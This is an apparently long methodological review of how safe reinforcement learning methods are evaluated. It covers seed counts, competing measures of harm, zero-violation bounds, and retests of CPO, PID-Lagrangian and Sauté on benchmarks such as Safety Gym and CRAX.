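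Random variation is more misleading when researchers leave out bad runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticizes the not uncommon practice of reporting only the best of several runs. Picking the best five of ten raises a method's average by about 0.74 standard deviations if the results are normally distributed. For the plain rule on PointGoal1, that would add 2.3 to the return, nearly three times the gap between it and the fixed multiplier.

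Colas and colleagues show that a pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the spread of results by 40%. In their example, that error would lead a researcher to plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

### What large seed studies found

The survey *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 seeds as standard practice. In safe RL, Ray and colleagues used three seeds for the original Safety Gym results.

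Tomilin and colleagues measured how much adding seeds reduces the uncertainty of scores in CRAX. They trained all eight algorithms, including unconstrained PPO, with 20 seeds on each of the eight tasks at the lowest difficulty level. They calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score for different numbers of seeds, averaging over algorithms and over return and cost. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

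They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That is reasonable for describing one method but less so for comparing two. If two independent averages are each uncertain by 22%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 31%, so a reported gain of 20% could easily be noise.

The interval also varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

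On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs gave similar results by chance. A confidence interval can't reveal this, because it estimates the spread from the same few runs. The CRAX tuning sweep used three seeds per setting, and two of its three tasks were Reacher Reach and Point Push, so its smaller differences should be given little weight.

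The most demanding estimate comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments, all without safety constraints, repeating each combination about 334,000 times, for a total of about 37 million runs. They treated the results as ground truth, then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from them at each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds. For each one, they combined each algorithm's scores across the environments and computed bootstrap confidence intervals.

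When all environments were weighted equally, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often unless each algorithm was run with roughly 100 seeds per environment. Another weighting, designed so that no algorithm could rank first merely because the weights favored it, gave valid intervals with fewer seeds, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Reliably identifying the best algorithm took hundreds of seeds per environment, and sometimes a thousand or more.

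These numbers come from a harder comparison than most safe RL papers make. Jordan and colleagues wanted to find the best of up to eight algorithms, several of them close in performance, while correcting for many comparisons. They found that fewer seeds sufficed when the algorithms were well separated, and that testing on more environments also reduced the uncertainty. A paper that claims a large gain over one baseline may need only ten seeds. But safe RL methods must also satisfy a cost limit, a difficulty that their experiment did not include.

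Later researchers have accepted the diagnosis more readily than the proposed seed counts. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) follows the earlier call for experiments that explain how an algorithm works, but still averages over five seeds. Many of its experiments examine large effects, for which five may be enough. Running extra seeds is also getting faster. CRAX needs 13 minutes per run for PPO on Reacher Reach, so at that speed 203 seeds for each of two methods would take less than four days on one graphics processor.

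### An average cost just below the limit

On PointButton1 at a limit of 25, the PID rule passed in Spoor and colleagues' experiments with an average cost of 24.85, but the standard deviation over ten seeds was 8.39. If the costs of individual runs are roughly normal, the share of runs above the limit is

$$P(\text{cost} > 25) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{25 - 24.85}{8.39}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.018) \approx 0.49$$

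About half the trained policies would therefore break the limit that the method is said to satisfy. Even the average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 31.

The plain rule had a higher average cost, 26.73 ± 2.30, which made it infeasible, and about 77% of its runs would exceed the limit. But its costs vary much less. By the same calculation, one in ten PID runs would have a cost above 35.6, compared with 29.7 for the plain rule. An engineer worried about getting a very unsafe policy could reasonably prefer the plain rule.

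Such cases are common. Across the eight tasks and two limits, the two update rules produced 21 feasible results, and in 16 of them the average cost was less than one standard deviation below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, at least about one run in six would exceed the limit in each of these. The normal approximation is poor for some results. On HalfCheetah, for example, the PID rule's cost was 16.76 ± 28.28, and a normal distribution would put more than a quarter of the runs below zero. A few very unsafe runs probably account for that spread.

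Spoor and colleagues point out that methods that are safe on average may still produce runs that violate the constraint, and ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. On PointButton1, if the spread stayed the same, the average cost would have to fall to about 11 for 95% of PID runs to stay below 25. That would probably sacrifice much of the return, since setting the limit to 10 cut the PID rule's return by 29% and still left the average cost above 11.

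### Measures of harm and what they leave out

The average final cost is only one way to score safety. The following measures are all in use.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average final cost | Mean episode cost of the trained policies | A few very unsafe runs or episodes |
| Share over the limit | Share of runs or episodes with a cost above d | How far above d they are |
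| Violation magnitude | Average excess over d among the violating episodes | How many episodes violate |
| Cost rate | All costs during training divided by all steps | Swings between safe and unsafe periods |
| Cumulative violation | Average excess over d during training, divided by d | Any harm below the limit |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst half | Typical behaviour |
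| Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) | Longest unbroken unsafe stretch, as a share of the episode | Many short violations |

The same name can also refer to different measures. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on ADRC Lagrangian methods, define the violation rate as the share of training episodes that breach the constraint. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines it as the share of 100 test episodes with any violation. If the limit were 25 unsafe steps per episode, a policy with exactly 20 in every episode would have a violation rate of 0% by the first definition and 100% by the second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) counts violations only among policy updates near the limit, and allows a soft margin before counting a policy as unsafe.

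Violation magnitude, which Zhang and colleagues also report, can increase when a method becomes safer. Suppose three episodes exceed the limit by 5, 5 and 50, an average of 20. If the two mild violations disappear, the average rises to 50.

Measurements taken during training can reverse a ranking based on the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues found that P3O, which raises its penalty when the policy violates the cost limit, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of CRAX's eight tasks at the lowest difficulty. It also had the highest cumulative violation of the four safe methods they compared on that measure, on all but one task. On Humanoid Velocity, where a human-shaped robot must respect a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the cost limit itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit while learning that task, though all four satisfied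 it at the end.

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to measures that count only the excess over the limit because, they argue, equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. Cumulative violation, one such measure, handles oscillating costs better. At a limit of 25, a run that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 0.5, while a run that stays at 25 scores 0. But a run that stays at 24 also scores 0, the same as a run that incurs no cost.

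The ranking of algorithms also depends on how researchers combine return and safety. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the highest return among the algorithms within the safety limit eight times, more than any other algorithm, but it met the limit in only 71% of the combinations. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96% and ranked first twice. Unconstrained PPO also ranked first twice, because on some tasks the most rewarding behaviour happens to stay under the limit.

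### Consecutive unsafe steps

The newest of these measures, EMCC, comes from Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They argue that a robot which spends eight steps in a row inside a hazard behaves more dangerously than one which briefly crosses its edge several times, even if the total cost is the same. The brief crossings also teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. To compute EMCC, they

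1. find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each training episode and divide it by the episode's length;
2. take the highest value in each batch of episodes;
3. average these values over a third of training, in their experiments using only the worst tenth of the batches.

On the Point robot's Circle task, with three seeds, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17 and a final cost of 74.7, against 0.33 and 182.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. Both final costs were far above the limit of 25, but TRPO-Lagrangian looked safer on both measures. In the middle third of training, however, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.26 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.77, which means that TRPO-Lagrangian's worst unsafe stretches took up about three quarters of an episode.

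Part of this difference could come from the second step of the calculation. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian collected one, and the worst of 20 episodes is usually worse than a single episode. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a long unsafe stretch. About 18% of 20-episode batches would then include at least one such episode, so every batch in the worst tenth would have one. With one episode per batch, only 1% of batches would, which is a tenth of the worst tenth. Batch size cannot explain the whole difference, since CPO also collected 20 episodes per batch and had an EMCC of 0.35.

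EMCC can also make an unsafe policy look good. In Circle2D, a small environment that Eckel and colleagues built for the study, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest route. Because its unsafe stretches were short, it had the lowest EMCC late in training on three of the four levels. Its final cost on those levels, however, was 9 or more against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

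Their results also differ between the average and the worst cases. On the Point robot's Goal task, CPO had an average final cost of 42.6 and SAC-Lagrangian 57.1. In the worst half of episodes, the averages were 85.2 and 83.0. CPO's figure for the worst half is exactly twice its overall average, so its other episodes had no cost. CPO's large advantage in average cost therefore disappears in the worst half, where the gap of 2.2 is too small to rank the methods with three seeds and ten test episodes.

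### Two methods that swap places

A small amount of data can support opposite claims. In an invented example, methods P and Q have the same return and five training runs each, and the cost limit is 25.

| Method | Final costs of the five runs | Average | Runs over the limit | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 5, 10, 10, 60 | 18 | 1 | 60 |
| Q | 22, 22, 23, 24, 24 | 23 | 0 | 24 |

Both methods are feasible on average. Researchers proposing P could truthfully report a 22% lower cost, and those proposing Q that only Q kept every run within the limit. The better choice depends on how someone will use the method. If engineers can train several policies in simulation, test them and discard the bad ones, P is more attractive because four of its five policies are much safer than any of Q's. If they can train only one policy, on a physical robot, P's run with a cost of 60 matters more.

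Five runs per method are too few to establish either claim statistically. P's costs vary so much that, by the seed formula, confirming a difference of 5 in average cost would take about 175 runs per method. The difference between one failure in five runs and none in five could easily be due to chance.

If authors decide which measure to emphasise after seeing the results, their method is more likely to look safer by chance. Suppose two methods are equally safe and a paper compares them on three independent measures. The new method will then be ahead on at least one of them with probability 7/8. Real measures of harm are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but the reversals above show that they are far from identical.

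### What zero violations can establish

A clean record feels like stronger evidence than a low average, but how much it proves depends on the number of trials. If the true probability of a violation is p, then n independent episodes will all be clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

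$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes. By the *rule of three*, even if all 128 were free of violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or about one episode in 43. If all 100 test episodes in the multi-agent study were free of violations, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000 takes about 3,000 violation-free episodes.

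The upper bound depends slightly on how the interval is calculated. For an event that never occurs in 50 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, while the two-sided Wilson interval used in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives 7.1%.

The trials must also match the claim. Test episodes of one trained policy are evidence about that policy in the environment where it was tested. A claim that a *method* produces safe policies has to be tested across training runs, which are far fewer than test episodes. If all ten training runs of a method end below the cost limit, up to 26% of future runs could still end above it. Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 training runs with no failures.

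## What happened when published rankings were tested again

A team that tests a published method again can change the seeds, the code or the task. What a failure means depends on which of these changed.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation tests

A *reproduction* reruns the original code on the original task. A *replication* rebuilds the method from its description and runs it on the same task. A *generalisation test* tries the method on a different task.

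| Retest | Stays the same | Changes | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Code and task | Seeds, computer, software versions | The result was luck, or it depended on a setting the paper left out |
| Replication | Task and published description | Code | An undocumented detail produced the result, or one of the two programs has a bug |
| Generalisation test | Method | Task | The gain is limited to certain tasks |

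A successful reproduction makes luck a less likely explanation, but it repeats any bug in the code, badly tuned baseline or cost limit that favoured the method. A successful generalisation test is stronger evidence that the method itself is better, because fewer quirks of the original setup carry over.

The main retests of CPO, PID-Lagrangian and Sauté all changed both the code and the task. If a gain disappears in such a retest, nobody can tell which change was responsible, and the original result may still hold for the original task.

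### CPO's original result

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks in 2017. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running along a wide circle, but only a narrow strip through the middle is safe. For the simplest robot, a point-mass, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre, so the best safe route ran up one edge of the strip and down the other. In Gather, a robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The researchers trained a simulated point-mass and a simulated four-legged ant on both tasks, and a simulated humanoid on Circle only.

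The main baseline for CPO was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method. It used the same kind of trust-region update as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, with five seeds for the point-mass and ten for the other robots. PDO usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected during training. On Circle, the ant's cost under PDO spiked after about 350 updates, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier did not rise fast enough. CPO's reported advantage was therefore mostly in safety during training.

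The baseline may have been slower than necessary. Achiam and colleagues tried multiplier learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and kept 0.01, which did better. Since this was the highest value they tried, a higher one might have done better still. Stooke and colleagues later found that raising this rate reduced cost swings, though on a different task.

### CPO on Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, a team that included Achiam, ran CPO on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. They divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. For the final cost, they used the excess over the limit:

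$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{J_{c,\text{PPO}} - d}$$

A violation of 0 means the method met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. In the next table, the first three columns of numbers are averages over all 18 environments, and the last three give the violation for each robot.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
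|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |

CPO removed about 41% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed at least 97%. CPO's return was more than twice as high as theirs, but it achieved that return by exceeding the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian is close to PDO, the 2017 baseline, so nearly the same comparison gave the opposite result from the one in 2017.

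The finding is more credible because Achiam, who worked on both papers, knew how to run CPO and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

### Why CPO did worse

Chance is the least likely explanation. Each method had 54 runs, three seeds in each of 18 environments, and CPO's constraint violation was far higher than either Lagrangian method's on every robot.

Some evidence supports Ray and colleagues' explanation that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tests. In Circle, the safe strip never moves, whereas Safety Gym changes its layout every episode. The differences between robots also fit this explanation. CPO left about a third of the excess cost on Point and Car, but on the four-legged Doggo it exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. Still, difficulty cannot fully explain the results, because TRPO-Lagrangian kept its violation at 0.022 or less on all three robots.

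Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for CPO's constraint violations. If CPO's linear prediction of the next policy's cost is regularly too low, the policy can stay above the limit. A Lagrangian method makes similar errors, but its multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, so it can eventually compensate for a persistent error. This explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the mechanism.

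Tuning could have contributed, because CPO is sensitive to a setting that controls how far ahead it estimates costs. Achiam and colleagues had tried values of 0.5, 0.92 and 1. The first two worked about equally well, but with the more complex robots, a value of 1 made CPO greatly overestimate how strongly a change in the policy would affect the cost, and it took unsafe steps as a result. Ray and colleagues tuned by hand, so they could easily have chosen a value that hurt CPO's performance by accident.

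The last possible explanation for CPO's large violation is that Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, which adds the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to each step's cost and so works as a safety margin. However, CPO nearly satisfied the limit without the predictor in Achiam and colleagues' own tests, so leaving it out is unlikely to explain such a large violation. The margin might matter more in harder environments, and running CPO on Safety Gym with the predictor switched on would test this.

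### Later tests of CPO

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) supports part of the original claim. In its experiments, a robot hand had to move an object to a new position without breaking a boundary constraint, which the researchers set at three levels of intensity. CPO violated the constraint less often than ordinary TRPO and a version of TRPO that subtracts the cost from the reward, both during and after training. All the trained policies completed the task at least 95% of the time, but CPO needed more data to learn. The result agrees with CPO's 2017 advantage over fixed penalties, but the experiments had no Lagrangian baseline, so they cannot settle the disputed comparison.

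CPO's results on the public suites are mixed. It was nearly the best feasible method on Hopper in Ji and colleagues' SafePO experiments, but it ended well above the limit on the Point robot's Goal task in Eckel and colleagues' experiments. CPO can satisfy a constraint on some tasks, but there is little evidence that it has a general advantage over Lagrangian methods.

Some researchers still repeat the 2017 conclusion that CPO enforces constraints better than primal-dual optimisation. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) lists this among CPO's main advantages and cites the original paper. Stooke and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on Safety Gym.

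### PID-Lagrangian

The PID-Lagrangian paper reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Stooke and colleagues based this on two quantities, the final return and the total violation over all training updates:

$$C = \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

They varied the multiplier's learning rate on Doggo's level 2 Goal task, with and without the proportional term. With the term, agents reached combinations of high return and low total violation that the plain rule did not reach at any learning rate. Both methods got the same sweep, except that the new method was also tried with two strengths of the proportional term, so the gain is unlikely to come from an under-tuned baseline.

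Stooke and colleagues' claim to have improved on the scores of Ray and colleagues is harder to assess because their policy network had a memory of earlier observations, which the original baselines lacked, and their cost limit was 50 instead of 25. Their comparison with the plain rule doesn't have this problem because both versions used the same network and limit.

Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference in final performance in their 2022 tests. They did see some improvement during training, especially in its stability, so their result is compatible with the 2020 claim, which was mainly about violations during training.

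The apparent reversal in the 2026 test by Tomilin and colleagues depends on the cost threshold of 25. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PID-Lagrangian was feasible in 79% and plain PPO-Lagrangian in 96%. PID-Lagrangian's five failures had average costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and the plain version's only failure had a cost of 25.3, so both methods would have passed every time with a threshold of 27.

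Margins this small depend on the particular runs. On Point Goal at the lowest difficulty, the same PID settings gave an average cost of 24.9 in the main comparison and 25.1 in the tuning runs. Returns were also split almost evenly, with the plain version higher in 12 combinations, the PID version higher in 11, and one tie.

CRAX's settings may explain part of the small overshoot. Tomilin and colleagues capped the integral term at 1 and gave it a weight of 0.01. If the cap applies to the running sum of violations, this term can add at most 0.01 to the multiplier. The proportional term must then supply the rest, but it is positive only while the cost is above the limit. Stooke and colleagues had warned that the method needs its integral term to eliminate lasting violations. The tuning runs only partly support this explanation. Raising the integral weight tenfold lowered the cost on Point Goal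 from 25.1 to 24.4, but reducing the weight tenfold did not raise the cost, which was 25.0.

The same benchmark provides good independent support for the 2020 claim. Tomilin and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on new tasks, several of which have no counterpart in Safety Gym. At the lowest difficulty, with ten seeds, PID-Lagrangian accumulated less violation during training than the plain version on every task where either exceeded the limit. PID-Lagrangian thus seems to make training safer, as its inventors intended. It is less clear whether it also produces better final policies. It led the baselines in HASARD, but Spoor and colleagues found that the better rule depended on the task and the limit.

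### Sauté's claim of almost sure safety

Sauté aims to keep the total cost within the limit in every episode, or *almost surely*. Sootla and colleagues achieve this in theory by adding the remaining allowance z to what the agent observes:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $c_t$ is the current step's cost and $\gamma_c$ is the cost discount factor. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty in place of the task reward. Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy avoids it, that policy is also the best one that stays within the limit with probability 1. A computer needs a finite penalty, so the practical algorithm only approximates this result. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced new ones. Sootla and colleagues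 attribute these to numerical problems.

The original experiments support the claim on simple tasks. Sootla and colleagues trained five seeds per method and tested each policy in 100 episodes. On a pendulum task, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC had no violations, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods had some. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1, but by the rule of three, 500 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 0.6%.

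On Safety Gym, Sauté's own results fall short of almost sure safety because a few episodes exceeded the cost limit. Sauté still did better than TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which regularly exceeded the limit. Since the limit was roughly the average cost of an unconstrained agent, meeting it meant eliminating the worst episodes rather than lowering a high average.

### Sauté in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues found Sauté feasible in only 25% of CRAX's combinations. In the rest, its average costs ranged from 35.1 to 480.5 against a limit of 25, whereas PID-Lagrangian's failures were marginal. Three of Sauté's six successes came on tasks where unconstrained PPO also met the limit. The other three were the three levels of Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm must touch a target without passing over hazards. Sauté's costs on these levels were between 6.2 and 13.1, and at the lowest level it had the highest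 return of any feasible method. Sootla and colleagues had also reported good results on a robot-arm task, so CRAX partly confirms their claim as well.

Much of the gap could come from the discount factor for costs, which is 0.99 in CRAX instead of the original 1. If an agent incurs the same cost c at every step, z stays at 1 as long as

$$c = d\,(1-\gamma_c) = 25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

Over 1,000 steps this adds up to a cost of 250, ten times the limit, and the agent never receives a penalty. The total is 125 for CRAX's 500-step task and 500 for its 2,000-step tasks. In all 18 of Sauté's failures, the cost was below the task's total. Many would have been below it even without Sauté, because unconstrained PPO's cost was too. But in the four combinations where PPO's cost exceeded the total, Sauté's was below it.

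These figures are consistent with Sauté having satisfied a much looser constraint than the one Tomilin and colleagues used to score it. They are based on the assumptions that CRAX's code starts with the full limit of 25 as its allowance and that episodes run to full length. An episode ends early if the humanoid falls over, which would lower the total.

The choice of algorithm may also matter, since CRAX combines Sauté with PPO, whereas Sootla and colleagues used TRPO for all their harder tasks because the TRPO version lost less performance relative to its Lagrangian counterpart. CRAX's penalty of −1 per step may be too mild as well, but changing it did not fix the method. On Point Goal, a penalty of −20 lowered the cost from 93.6 to 12.2 but also lowered the return from 34.6 to −11.2. CRAX therefore shows that this version of Sauté, with these settings, is unsafe on most of CRAX's tasks.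 Running it with $\gamma_c = 1$ would be a fairer test of the original method.

### CRAX's overall ranking

Tomilin and colleagues also used CRAX to retest a wider range of methods. The benchmark's seven safe methods include CRPO, which improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it is not, and PPO-Cost, which subtracts the cost from the reward. CPO is not included. The next table shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty each method had the highest return among the feasible methods. The last column applies a looser pass mark to the same results.

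| Method | Highest feasible return | Feasible at 25 | Feasible at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |

Unconstrained PPO has the remaining two wins. With a pass mark of 27, P3O would have seven wins, FOCOPS six and CRPO five. The order at the top would stay the same, but CRPO would look much closer to the leaders.

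P3O and FOCOPS earned their rankings on different tasks. All six of FOCOPS's wins came on Goal, Push, Circle and Reach, while seven of P3O's eight came on the tasks in which a robot has to walk or run. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must not step on hazards, P3O earned 9,137 and FOCOPS 877. On the easiest level of Point Push, FOCOPS earned 64.3 within the limit, while P3O earned 47.7 and exceeded it. FOCOPS would have ranked first in a suite with only navigation tasks, whereas using only walking tasks would have favoured P3O.

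Ranking first also doesn't always show that a method is good. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, while every other feasible method earned 0.0. FOCOPS's lead on Push depends on the other methods' default clip value.

CRAX is an independent test of P3O and FOCOPS, since other groups invented these methods and did not choose its tasks. Both often earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods while staying within the limit.

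### The same algorithm in different code libraries

A retest usually relies on a *library*, a collection of ready-made implementations, and two libraries can implement the same algorithm differently. Tomilin and colleagues tested how much this matters for PPO-Lagrangian by training a four-legged ant robot with a speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe's implementation in Safety-Gymnasium. They kept the robot, speed limit (2.62 metres per second), cost limit (25) and episode length the same, and ran ten seeds for two million steps in each. The comparison is close to a replication, though the physics software also differed.

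Both versions ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25, but the CRAX version reached that return after about 1.0 million steps and the OmniSafe version after about 1.9 million. The CRAX version also exceeded the cost limit by less. If a researcher developed a new method in CRAX and took the baseline's learning curve from OmniSafe, the method could appear to learn almost twice as fast even if it were no better than the baseline.

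Even the untrained agents scored differently, with returns of about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. Both environments subtract a penalty for effort. CRAX clips every action to the permitted range before calculating the penalty, whereas OmniSafe's untrained policy can output very large actions that incur a large penalty before the simulator clips them. This difference is unrelated to safety and disappears as training goes on. The two versions also had different network sizes and optimiser settings, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the faster learning.

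Libraries also differ in how they apply the multiplier's learning rate. CRAX measures the violation per step rather than per episode, with a default rate of 3, so an excess cost of 10 per episode raises the multiplier by 0.15 at each update in the 200-step Reach task, 0.03 in the 1,000-step Goal task and 0.015 in the 2,000-step Push task. In a library that measures violations per episode, the same excess would raise the multiplier by the same amount in all three tasks. Copying the rate from one kind of library to the other would produce a very different method under the same name.

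The underlying algorithm can also vary. Ray and colleagues used a version of PPO that stops an update early when the policy has changed too much, instead of other common ways to stabilise training. CRAX follows the Brax version of PPO.

Implementation differences between libraries do not always affect the results. Sootla and colleagues ran some of their environments with a second library, Stable Baselines, and found no drastic differences in performance. Without such a check, researchers cannot know whether a baseline from another library is weaker because of its method or its code.

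## Practices that would make safety claims trustworthy

A safety claim is trustworthy, as the term is used here, if its truth does not depend on choices the authors could have made differently. Which choices matter depends on how the claim is worded. The truth of "In our maze, at a cost limit of 25, method B earned more than PPO-Lagrangian" can depend only on the seeds and the tuning, whereas that of "B is safer than Lagrangian methods" can also depend on the task, the limit, the measure of harm and the underlying algorithm. Authors can make a claim more trustworthy by testing more of these choices or by claiming less. Claiming less requires no further experiments, but a result that holds only in its authors' own simulator gives other people little reason to use the method.

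### Tasks and limits that the authors did not design

Testing a new method in at least one environment built by other people, at its published settings, guards against relying on a task that suits the method. It also lets readers spot a badly configured baseline by comparing its score with those reported elsewhere. The extra computation is moderate. A Safety-Gymnasium run took Spoor and colleagues about 23 processor-core hours, so running two methods with ten seeds each on one more task would take about 460 core-hours, or 29 hours on a 16-core computer.

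Testing on one extra environment gives little evidence of how algorithms rank overall. Patterson and colleagues simulated researchers who chose hyperparameters on two of six tasks and then tested on all six. Even with 100 runs per hyperparameter setting, the order of the four algorithms varied widely from one simulated paper to the next. When the simulated researchers chose hyperparameters on all six tasks, three runs per setting were enough to get the overall order right.

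If no public environment matches their problem, authors can still run the closest public task and say which part of the claim it leaves untested. For example, a method that keeps a robot from putting weight on certain feet should also be able to keep it under a speed limit.

Testing at several cost limits addresses the reversals that occur when only the limit changes. Spoor and colleagues recommend these limits for the eight tasks they studied:

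| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Point Circle | 20, 150 |
| Point Goal | 15, 40 |
| Point Button | 50, 150 |
| Point Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5, 400 |

Each task has at least one limit where the return-cost frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. The list omits the usual limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues compared the two multiplier rules at only five of these 17 combinations, so the list is a sensible proposal rather than a tested standard.

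A second limit doubles the number of final runs, because most methods need retraining for each limit. Spoor and colleagues also ask anyone who proposes a new task to publish its frontier. Matching their level of detail takes 25 multipliers with ten seeds each, or 5,750 core-hours per task. Their whole study used about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer. Eight multipliers with three seeds each would give a rougher curve for about 550 core-hours per task.

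Testing at extra limits is unnecessary if a regulation or a customer fixes the limit and the claim names it. It can also mislead readers if authors try five limits and report only the best two, so the practice works only if they report every limit they tried.

### Equal and disclosed tuning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fair tuning as giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which does not require identical hyperparameters. It says safe RL researchers should not choose settings by reward alone, and that reports should state whether the final evaluation reuses the runs used to choose the settings. It also recommends baselines that match the claim. A safe RL method is expected to beat unconstrained PPO on safety, so a stronger comparison would include PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a rule-based safety controller.

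*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is a good example of disclosure. Its authors tuned only CPPO, a Lagrangian baseline, because it had no established defaults for their tasks. They tried 12 combinations of settings per environment, with two seeds each in two environments and five in the third, and reran the leading candidates with 30 seeds before choosing. In two environments they also tried gains above the original grid's maximum, in one case raising the limit from 150 to 2,400. This guards against the problem with CPO's original baseline, whose best learning rate was the highest one tried. The basic grid took 24 or 60 runs per environment and let the authors rule out poor tuning as the reason for CPPO's failures.

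There is also evidence that careful tuning can settle a dispute. Researchers had disagreed about whether DDPG, a robot-control algorithm, explores better with random noise that is correlated over time or with uncorrelated noise. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings with three runs in each of 28 environments, then reran the chosen setting 30 times per environment. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise. The search alone took at least 3,024 runs, which would be impractical for many groups with a slow simulator.

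A disclosed budget still omits the tuning authors do while developing their own method, but giving the baselines a larger search budget partly compensates for this.

### Seeds, intervals and individual runs

Running more seeds reduces the effect of chance on the results, and confidence intervals show how much uncertainty remains. Jordan and colleagues estimate that highly cited papers that used one to five seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times more computing to get reliable intervals. Detecting a large gap between two methods takes far less computing.

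*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good model for reporting. It compares eight methods, each trained with the same ten seeds. It uses ten-episode tests to select one saved policy per seed, then evaluates that policy over 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method. Separating selection from evaluation keeps a lucky test from inflating the final score. The paper's main average, the interquartile mean, discards the best and worst quarters of the results, but the worst runs matter most for safety. The paper therefore also reports the largest violation and the lowest share of safe episodes for any seed.

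Extra test episodes take little compute. Running 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes ten million steps, less than a third of one training run by Spoor and colleagues. But these episodes do not replace extra training runs, because they all come from the same ten policies.

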